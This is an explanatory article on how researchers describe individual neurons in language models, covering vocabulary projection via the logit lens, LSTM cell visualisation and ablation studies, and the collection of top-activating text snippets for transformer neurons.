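# Describing Neurons in Language Models with Activating Text Snippets and the Logit Lens

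## Neurons, hidden states and vocabulary scores

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It computes these probabilities using small units called neurons, often hundreds of thousands of them. At each position in the text, every neuron outputs one number, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this number is far from zero. Training sets the weights used to compute these activations. Engineers don't choose what each neuron does, so researchers have to work it out after training.

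Researchers describe a neuron in two ways. One is to collect activating snippets, short passages on which the neuron fires strongly, and look for what they share. The other is to calculate which words in the model's vocabulary the neuron makes more or less likely. This calculation uses the same matrix as the logit lens, a technique for getting a prediction from a model's intermediate hidden states as if they were final.

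### From text to scores and back

A model first splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this research, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each token has one row in an embedding matrix, and the model looks up that row to turn the token into a vector, which in Llama is a list of 4,096 numbers. All later computation is arithmetic on vectors, and the vector at a given layer and text position is called the hidden state there.

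The model turns its final hidden state into token scores by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, called its logit, is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as that token's column. Logits can be any real numbers, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three would not change them, and a neuron that raised every token's logit equally would have no direct effect on the prediction.

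Just before this last multiplication, a modern transformer normalises the hidden state. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned multipliers. Llama models use a simpler variant that does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In both cases the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of any one contribution to the hidden state on the logits depends a little on all the others.

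### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network goes through the text one token at a time and carries a single state along with it. In the simplest version the new state is

h_t = tanh(W x_t + V h_{t−1})

where x_t is the embedding of the current token, h_{t−1} is the state left over from the previous step, and W and V are weight matrices. All that the network retains of the earlier text has to fit into h. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector of memory cells, c, and a set of gates with values between 0 and 1:

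c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t,  h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate f sets how much of each old cell value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate value g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. A neuron in such a network is one entry of the cell state c or the hidden state h. A cell whose forget gate stays near 1 can hold its value over a long stretch of text, so a high activation at one token may be caused by much earlier text.

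A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for every position and passes all of them up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), which works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update for layer i as

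r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a is the attention output, m is the MLP output and r(0) is the token's embedding.

The final hidden state is a sum, so multiplying it by U is the same as multiplying each term by U and adding up the results. With the normalisation factor held fixed, every attention head and every MLP block therefore makes its own direct contribution to each token's logit. Ferrando and colleagues write out this decomposition in full, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), identifies the additive structure as the property behind the logit lens. The decomposition captures only direct effects. A block in layer 5 also changes what layers 6 and above receive, and its direct contribution does not include that influence.

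### The neuron in a transformer

In the original design an MLP block computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the hidden state. The matrix W_in expands x into a longer inner vector, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry of that vector separately, and W_out brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of the inner vector, after σ, is a neuron. Written neuron by neuron, the block's output is a weighted sum:

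MLP(x) = Σ a_i w_out(i), with a_i = σ(w_in(i) · x)

Neuron i has an input vector, w_in(i), which determines when it fires, and an output vector, w_out(i), which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Some authors call these the neuron's key and value, by analogy with memory lookup. The activation changes from token to token, but the output vector is fixed.

Most recent models use a gated MLP instead. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give the formula as

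MLP(x) = W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

A gated neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and its activation is the product σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x). In Llama, σ is the SiLU function, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. When w_gate · x is strongly negative, the activation is therefore near zero, whatever w_in contributes. When w_gate · x is large and positive, the activation has the same sign as w_in · x, so the neuron can fire strongly in the negative direction. It then adds its output vector with a minus sign, which lowers the scores of tokens it would otherwise raise. A gated neuron can therefore need two descriptions, one for each sign. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these neurons in each, or nearly 459,000 in total.

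### Why single neurons, and why perhaps not

A layer's activity can be described by its individual neurons, by sums of two neurons, or by any of the infinitely many other mixtures of all 14,336. Neurons are a reasonable place to start because the function σ acts on each one separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain why this matters by considering a network with no nonlinearity, only two matrices in a row. An engineer could rotate the vector between the matrices by any angle, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output, so the individual entries of that vector have no special significance. With σ between the matrices, the same rotation can change the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons with inputs 1 and −1, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is (1, 0). If the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees before σ is applied and rotated back afterward, the output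 is (1, −1). The individual entries therefore matter to the computation, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The gates and the tanh of a recurrent network also act entry by entry, so the same argument applies to its cells.

The blocks only add to the residual stream, so there is no comparable reason to study its entries one by one. Arora and colleagues showed how much the choice of unit matters by looking for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that handle subject-verb agreement. A circuit is a small set of units that preserves the behaviour when every other unit is set to its average activation. Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output (the vector after W_out), which earlier comparisons had used in place of neurons. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores.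 This matched the circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

A privileged basis makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee, that a neuron means something by itself. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Other researchers found neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and neurons that respond to one thing are called monosemantic. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, fired for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in one small language model fired on academic citations, English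 dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Zhang and colleagues define as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. It is unclear whether networks get near that bound, according to *what are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, because the estimate accounts for storing features but not for computing with them. If features do outnumber neurons, some neurons will represent several features.

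Polysemanticity differs from superposition. A network could have as many features as neurons but place them at an angle to the neuron axes, which would make its neurons polysemantic without superposition. Finding a neuron with two meanings is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The difference also matters in practice, because superposition implies that studying neurons individually will never give a clean account of the network, and that researchers need to train a second model to separate the first one's features.

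By late 2026 this was an open dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he labels a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic vision examples. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles", his term for the two signs of a neuron's activation, have one main job. He grants that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), reports a firmer measurement from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a selection of specialised MLP blocks called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

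Within the month, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applying the same 2.9 percent allowance to 23 open models. As model size increased within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number to describe rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The result does not affect Cammarata's 90 percent, because it measures how many neurons matter, not how many meanings each one has.

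### What makes a neuron fire, and what it promotes

Most evidence for polysemanticity comes from a neuron's inputs, namely the variety of texts on which it fires. Its outputs can look quite different. Avrahamy and colleagues describe the basic operation, vocabulary projection, which multiplies a neuron's output vector by U to give each token a score. The highest scores mark the tokens that the neuron promotes, and the lowest mark those that it suppresses.

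Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example of a neuron whose output is easier to interpret than its triggers. The neuron, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", although its triggers alone make it look polysemantic. An automated description based on when the neuron activates does not mention the name. Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than monosemanticity, since a neuron might still contribute different concepts on different occasions, for instance one with each sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* treats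 a neuron as a fixed vector for steering the model, with the context setting how much of it to add.

### The 2021 proposal to tag neurons with text

Researchers were describing neurons in vision models by the inputs that activate them well before transformers became the main object of study. The January 2021 post *Transparency and AGI safety* summarises how the circuits programme at OpenAI did this. Researchers tagged each neuron with the training images that activated it most, or with a synthetic image optimised to do so, and published the results for several models on a site called OpenAI Microscope. They then looked for closely connected neurons, guessed what each group computed, and tested the guess, for example on many more images. In one case, a neuron whose top images were all black and white had large negative weights from neurons that fired on bright colours, which suggested that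 it detected black and white by the absence of those colours. The post proposed tagging neurons in recurrent networks with text snippets that strongly activate them, and linked to existing work of this kind. Such studies of LSTMs went back to 2015.

It also set out three worries about the programme, and they have aged well.

One difficulty was the amount of computation, which grows with the size of the network and the dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, tagging with a billion tokens of text would mean computing and comparing about 460 trillion activations. To reduce this work, the post suggested first finding tightly connected groups of neurons, then seeing which groups respond to sample inputs and tagging only the neurons in the most active groups. This shortcut could miss the many small weights that connect a group to the rest of the network.

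The shortcut and the whole programme also assume modular structure. If every neuron responded equally to every input, the tags would be useless. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for modular structure in Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ranked neurons by their influence on the model's predictions over ten million prompts and grouped those that were repeatedly influential together. They then removed each group, or removed everything else in the same layers, to see whether the prediction changed. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, against 3 percent for a random baseline. So modules exist, but this method leaves most prompts unexplained, and its failure to find a group does not prove that none exists.

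One of their groups also supports a suspicion from the 2021 post that a network may store the same ability redundantly. Six neurons in six layers make the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Switching off all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, barely changed the predictions. Removing any one of the six then made almost no difference either, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered, even though one of them could produce most of the effect alone.

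The third worry, subjective labels, is harder to resolve by measurement. A person looks at a finite number of examples and decides that a neuron detects black-and-white images, when it may be responding to something that tends to accompany them. The post describes every neuron as a function from inputs to activations, with the top examples as a few samples from it. An engineer has supplied labels such as "cat" or "car" for an image classifier's output neurons, but hidden neurons have no such labels. Comparing a neuron's activations with labels that people have given to the same data yields a number, but people still choose the labels. Tigges and colleagues raise a related difficulty when they note that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept.

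Text models have an advantage here because each output logit corresponds to a token. Vocabulary projection lets a researcher express a hidden neuron as scores over the same tokens without choosing any examples, but someone still has to decide what the twenty top-scoring tokens have in common.

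## Snippets that activate neurons in recurrent networks

In 2021, *Transparency and AGI safety* proposed tagging recurrent neurons with text. Researchers had already been doing something similar by hand for six years, mostly on LSTMs, which were then widely used and predate recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV. Their networks were tiny by current standards. Some researchers chose neurons by looking at coloured text and others by deleting units and measuring the damage, and this choice strongly affects what the snippets prove.

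### How to read a memory cell

An LSTM memory cell holds a single number, c. At every step the network updates it using the forget gate f, the input gate i and the candidate g, and the output gate o sets how much of it reaches the hidden state h. The three gates and the candidate all depend on the same vector, z_t, which joins the input from the layer below to the layer's whole hidden state from the previous step. Each has its own weights:

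f_t = sigm(w_f · z_t), i_t = sigm(w_i · z_t), o_t = sigm(w_o · z_t), g_t = tanh(w_g · z_t)

The sigmoid function, sigm, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose a cell tracks whether the text is inside a quotation. At the opening mark, a forget gate near 0 clears the old value and an input gate near 1 writes a candidate near 1, so c becomes about 1. Inside the quotation, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so c hardly changes. At the closing mark, the network writes a candidate near −1. If both marks are the same character, the network needs the previous hidden state to determine which value to write, because that state can indicate whether a quotation is already open.

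Small differences in how close the forget gate is to 1 greatly change how long a stored value lasts. If nothing new is written, a gate of 0.9 halves the value in under seven steps. After 230 steps, a gate of 0.99 leaves about a tenth of it, and a gate of 0.999 leaves about four fifths.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) shows what a cell does by running text through the network and colouring each character by tanh(c) at that point, from red at −1 to blue at +1. A quotation cell appears as stretches of one colour that start and stop at the quotation marks. The colours show what the cell stores, even while its output gate is shut and the rest of the network cannot use it. However, they barely distinguish between large values of c, which is a running sum and can go well beyond 1. A c of 3 and a c of 6 both give a tanh above 0.99, so a cell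 that went on counting past 3 would look as if it had stopped.

### The character models of 2015

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and in source code from the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters full of brackets and indentation. In the best LSTM for each text, they looked for cells whose activations, shown as colours on the text, followed a recognisable pattern.

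"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" describes several cells that respond to recognizable features of text. One cell's activation starts high on each line and falls with each character until the next newline, so it can be used to measure line length. Others activate inside quotations, inside comments and strings, or inside the parentheses after an "if" statement. Another activates more strongly as the code becomes more deeply indented.

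The quotation cell is the most interesting of these because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the error signal in training travelled back through only 100. Training could not directly connect a failure to predict a closing quotation mark with an opening mark 150 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible, since an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, and a rule like "hold the value until the next quotation mark" does not depend on length.

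They supported the pictures with two kinds of measurement. They recorded how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1, and found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time, which they describe as nearly perfect integrators. But 0.9 is a loose threshold for that, because by the arithmetic above, a gate just over it would lose a quotation within a couple of dozen characters. They also compared the LSTM with a model that predicts from only the last 20 characters. On closing braces in the Linux code, the two did about equally well when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Beyond that the LSTM was clearly better, and its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. This shows that the network as a whole retains long-range information, but nobody removed the highlighted cells to test whether the advantage depended on them.

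In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) estimated that "about 5%" of cells were interpretable, and he could not interpret a large portion of the others. One network in the post, trained on Shakespeare, had three layers of 512 cells, so 5 percent would be about 77 cells. He gave no procedure for deciding which cells count as interpretable, so the figure is an experienced researcher's impression.

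The post's coloured passages can also reveal detailed behaviour. In a model trained on Wikipedia source, one neuron is active inside the double square brackets that mark links, but it switches on only after the second bracket. Karpathy guesses that another neuron tracks whether there have been one or two brackets. A different neuron's activation drops sharply after the first "w" of "www", which may help the model produce the right number of w's. The colours show h, the cell's output, rather than tanh(c), so they don't show everything the cell stores. Karpathy calls his readings "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed over many units.

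### From a passage to its cells

Looking through cells one at a time is slow and favours patterns that are obvious at a glance. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool that instead lets the user start with a passage and find which cells are active on it.

Suppose the user selects "a little prince" and sets a threshold of 0.3. The tool finds every cell whose value is at least 0.3 on all three words. The user can also require the cells to be below the threshold on the word just before or just after the selection, which removes cells that are on most of the time. The tool then searches the dataset for other passages and ranks them by how many of the cells it found also stay at or above the threshold throughout the passage. It breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer other active cells. The user sees the top 50 passages, optionally with part-of-speech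 tags or other annotations shown in colour.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a two-layer LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, though they began with different words. When they selected text starting with "has invited", the matches were verb phrases. They note that the tool can only offer clues, so they investigated this one further without it. They computed the set of active cells for every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the Treebank and projected the sets onto a plane. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate clusters, although the network had not been trained to distinguish them.

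That evidence concerns sets of cells, and the results for single cells were discouraging. In text, a single cell rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotations, brackets and commas. The results were clearer for pop songs. In a network trained on 219,000 chords, single cells switched on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved. The exceptions in text are much the same patterns that Karpathy and colleagues displayed, which suggests that selected examples give too favorable an impression of how often single cells have a clear meaning.

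Another limitation of the threshold is that it treats only high values as on, so a cell that goes strongly negative over a passage counts as off. Some of the best-understood LSTM units store information in strongly negative values, as the work on grammatical number below shows.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) tested whether a model trained only to predict text would also learn something useful for other tasks. They were not looking for interpretable neurons. They trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time, for about a month. They then ran reviews through the network and fitted a logistic regression to predict from the final value of every cell whether a review was positive or negative.

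They fitted the regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. The penalty helped most when they had few labelled examples, which suggested that only a few of the 4,096 units were relevant. One unit stood out when they inspected how much each contributed. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on this value alone classified 92.30 percent of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together.

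Radford and colleagues then tested the unit's effect on the model's output by fixing its value at +1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote new reviews. At +1 the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints, though the reviews written at −1 sometimes included a positive sentence. They thought this might be because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews more than five to one in the training data. Still, the test shows that changing the unit changes what the model writes, which coloured text cannot show.

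Radford and colleagues also suggested that nearly all the model's information about sentiment sat in this one unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that by retraining the classifier without it. Their accuracies, in percent, cover two sets of short film reviews (SST and MR), one of customer reviews (CR) and the longer IMDB reviews:

| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
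|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on any dataset, and on SST accuracy rises slightly. Using it alone lowers accuracy by about three points on the shorter texts. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. So the claim that sentiment is concentrated in this neuron was too strong. The neuron is still remarkable, since it takes on the order of a hundred ordinary units to match it.

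Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs but didn't change the language model, so the neuron may still matter to the model. Their result shows that other units carry the same information, which is consistent with the generation test's finding that the model's writing responds to this neuron.

They also found a problem with using only the network's values at the end of a text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review, the accuracy of a classifier using all the final values fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, barely better than guessing. A classifier that averaged the values over the whole review still scored 89.13 percent. Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment unit as tracking local sentiment through the review, which is a better label than "the sentiment of the review". *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language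 Models* reports that in later large language models, a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment. A direction can mix many neurons, so this does not mean those models have a sentiment neuron.

### Number units, found by deletion

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) started from a behaviour, subject-verb agreement, and searched for the units responsible. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia, with no special training on agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", not with the nearer noun "cars". They gave the network the sentence up to the verb and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

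Units 776 and 988 stood out. Removing unit 776 hurt accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only for singular ones. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, the intact network chose the right verb 92.0 percent of the time, but removing unit 776 cut this to 48.0 percent, about chance. When a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb, removing unit 988 cut accuracy from 87.2 to 54.2 percent.

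These units work through their gates. Averaged over hundreds of sentences, the singular unit's input gate opens at a singular subject and mostly closes afterward, so that a later noun like "cars" does not overwrite the stored value. The forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, and the output gate opens just before it. The unit stores "singular" as a negative number, below −1. Its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the product is positive and raises those verbs' scores. Lakretz and colleagues thus describe the neuron both by the words that set it and by the words it promotes.

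They then looked for what controls the gates. A regression on all the units could predict how deeply nested each word was in its sentence. One heavily weighted unit, 1150, rises in value from the subject to the verb and then drops, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest those units receive. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes their forget gates toward 1 and their input gates toward 0, which preserves the stored number. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes such units as a possible signal for when to store number and when to release it.

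In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", however, no single deletion did much harm. Lakretz and colleagues found many other units that tracked only whether the most recent noun was singular or plural. When they removed ten of these together, accuracy on the simple sentences fell significantly more than it did in 1,000 trials that each removed ten random units. Shilov and colleagues later met the same redundancy problem with "an" in Llama. The results also depended on the test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing the singular unit, 988, had no comparable effect, so it would have looked unimportant without the constructed sentences.

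### The cells nobody picked

Coloured text is the weakest of these forms of evidence, but it is the only one that does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A classifier can examine every unit, but only for a labelled property, and a unit can predict that property even if the model does not use it. Ablation can show that the model depends on a unit for some behaviour, provided that no other unit can take over, but by itself it does not show what the unit represents. Lakretz and colleagues have the strongest case because they combined ablation with gate activity, connection weights and controlled sentences.

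*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) tried to cover a whole network more systematically than a gallery of selected neurons, which leaves most of them out. It ranks all the neurons, either by their weight in classifiers for linguistic properties or by how well they correlate with neurons in other models, and then tests the rankings by ablation.

A few cells with clear patterns are poor evidence about the rest. Someone looking through 1,500 cells on a few passages will probably find some that fit a pattern by coincidence. The fair test is to write down the description first and then check it on new text, as later work on automatic descriptions does when it scores them. Karpathy's 5 percent figure also doesn't imply that the other 95 percent of cells are meaningless. Some may respond to things that never occurred in the sample, or contribute to a code spread over many cells. Others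 may follow a pattern that a reader wouldn't recognise. For example, a regression on syntactic depth picked out unit 1150, which a person scanning coloured Wikipedia articles could easily have missed.

Even the line-length cell may have been only one part of how its network tracked line length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied the same skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer from Anthropic. They used features from a sparse dictionary instead of neurons, and found ten that respond to different but overlapping ranges of positions in the line. Together these features trace a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and removing that subspace hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a newline.

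At first, Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that all seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and reading the activating snippets did not make the differences clear. They saw the differences when they wrapped ordinary prose at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted each feature's average activation against the number of characters since the last newline.

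## Collecting activating snippets for every neuron in a transformer

Looking through coloured text cell by cell was slow even for LSTMs with about 1,500 cells, and Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons. Researchers therefore have a program do the searching. It runs a large body of text through the model once and keeps, for every neuron, the places where that neuron fired most strongly. The procedure is:

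1. Choose a corpus and cut it into inputs.
2. Give every neuron an empty list with room for k entries.
3. Run the model on a batch of inputs and read off every neuron's activation at each position.
4. Compare each new activation with the lowest one on that neuron's list. If the new one is higher, put it and its position in the corpus on the list and drop the lowest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the corpus runs out.
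6. Look up every stored position and save the text around it as a snippet.

The lists soon change only rarely. With k = 32 and four million positions in random order, only about 400 positions ever enter a given neuron's list, including those later displaced.

### Corpus, window and k

The choice of corpus matters because the same neuron can show different patterns in different corpora. The natural choice is the model's training text. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) used its model's own training set because the researchers assumed that the patterns a neuron detects come from there. Meta has not released Llama's training text, so a public snippet dataset for Llama-3-8B uses FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B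 and combined web text with a million real chatbot conversations. The researchers put the model's standard chat opening before each web passage so that the model processed it as a user's message.

The corpus also has to be large enough to contain the rare phrases that some neurons respond to. The Llama-3-8B dataset comes from four million inputs of 128 tokens each, or 512 million tokens. A phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens should appear in them about 51 times. However, only one position in each input, about three quarters of the way through, was considered for the lists. The phrase would fall on one of those positions 0.4 times on average, so the dataset would probably miss it. The neuron would still get 32 snippets, showing whatever else activated it most strongly, since even a neuron that never fires gets a full list.

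The window is the stretch of text saved around the firing token. In the Llama-3-8B dataset it has 64 tokens: 32 before the firing token, the token itself and 31 after it. The later tokens cannot have affected the activation, because the model reads from left to right, but they show a reader what the model should have predicted. The model had read 96 tokens before the firing token, so the snippet leaves out the first 64 of them, and a reader cannot tell whether something there made the neuron fire.

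*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) adapts the length of each snippet to the neuron. The procedure runs 10,000 prompts through the model and keeps the 20 that activate the neuron most. It then cuts text from the front of each prompt for as long as the neuron retains at least 80 percent of its original activation. Finally, it discards any prompt still longer than 100 tokens, which makes the snippets easy to read but excludes triggers that depend on distant text.

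Collections usually keep between 16 and 32 snippets for each neuron. Suppose that 5 percent of a neuron's strongest activations come from a second, unrelated meaning. A list of 16 snippets would include no example of that meaning 44 percent of the time, and a list of 32 would include none 19 percent of the time. Some programs take at most one snippet from each document so that a repetitive document can't fill the list.

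A longer list of top-activating snippets does not help if a neuron's second meaning produces only moderate activations. Choi and colleagues kept the top examples because earlier work had found them useful, but sometimes saw behaviour that depended on activations well below the top. The alternative is to sample snippets from the whole range of activations. OpenAI's dataset for GPT-2 XL (documented on Ecosyste.ms) includes random samples as well as the top texts.

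In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how much this choice matters for neurons and for the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to imitate an MLP block. They gave a language model judge ten snippets from each of two units and asked which unit another snippet came from. With top snippets, the judge did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features. When each set of ten was spread evenly over the unit's activation range, its accuracy on neurons fell noticeably relative to its accuracy on transcoder features. A neuron's top snippets are thus more consistent than its other snippets, and a label based on them may not fit its typical activations.

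### What it costs

The Llama-3-8B run took about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, at about 12,000 tokens a second. Storing every activation at two bytes each would have taken about 470 terabytes. The program stored only 32 positions per neuron, about 14.7 million in all, and looked up the text afterwards.

Collecting snippets takes little more computation than running the model over the corpus, although the 2021 post *Transparency and AGI safety* raised computation as a concern. Running the model takes about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, since each of its eight billion weights needs one multiplication and one addition. A billion tokens produce 460 trillion activations, but comparing them with the neurons' lists adds fewer than half a million operations per token, about 35,000 times fewer than running the model. At the same speed per operation, a model with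 a hundred times as many weights would need about 50 days on one GPU, or a day on 50 GPUs.

The code makes a large difference at this scale. A 2026 run on OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, took about five days on one A100 to process 20 million tokens, roughly 250 times fewer tokens per second. That run recorded more about each neuron, and the researchers say they could probably have made the code more efficient.

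Reading the snippets is much more work than collecting them. If a person spent five minutes on each neuron of Llama-3-8B, it would take about 19 working years. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* noted in 2023 that inspecting neurons by hand "doesn't scale well" and proposed giving the work to a language model.

In 2021, Chris Olah, who had led much of the early work on circuits, wrote in a text for Open Philanthropy's request for research proposals that studying small structures might never add up to an understanding of large models. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered by then had about 50,000 parameters. A reply, *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, argued that researchers should mostly not worry about this yet, because they rarely understood even the small pieces well. Snippet collections do little to settle the disagreement, because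 they provide a starting point for every neuron in a large model but don't show how the neurons work together.

### Labelling 160 neurons by hand

Geva and colleagues tested whether people could find patterns in the snippets of neurons chosen at random, which the LSTM galleries had not done. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, 65,536 in total, and was trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons from each layer and calculated each neuron's activation at the end of every prefix of every training sentence. The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.

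Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They described each pattern and classified it as shallow, such as a repeated word or phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic. These are some of their labels:

| Layer | Pattern | One of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" (shallow) | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
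| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" (both) | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | Being part of something (semantic) | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range (semantic) | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television shows (semantic) | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

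The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes matched at least one of these patterns. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16.

Neurons averaged 3.6 patterns each but may have fewer unrelated meanings, since one prefix could belong to several patterns and some patterns overlap. Common patterns can also reach the threshold of three prefixes by chance. If 6 percent of all prefixes end in "the", then three or more of 25 random prefixes will do so about 19 percent of the time. Geva and colleagues considered three matches unlikely by chance, which is true of a rarer word like "substitutes". Only one student labelled each neuron, and no student labelled sets of random prefixes for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many patterns someone looking for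 them would find in any 25 prefixes.

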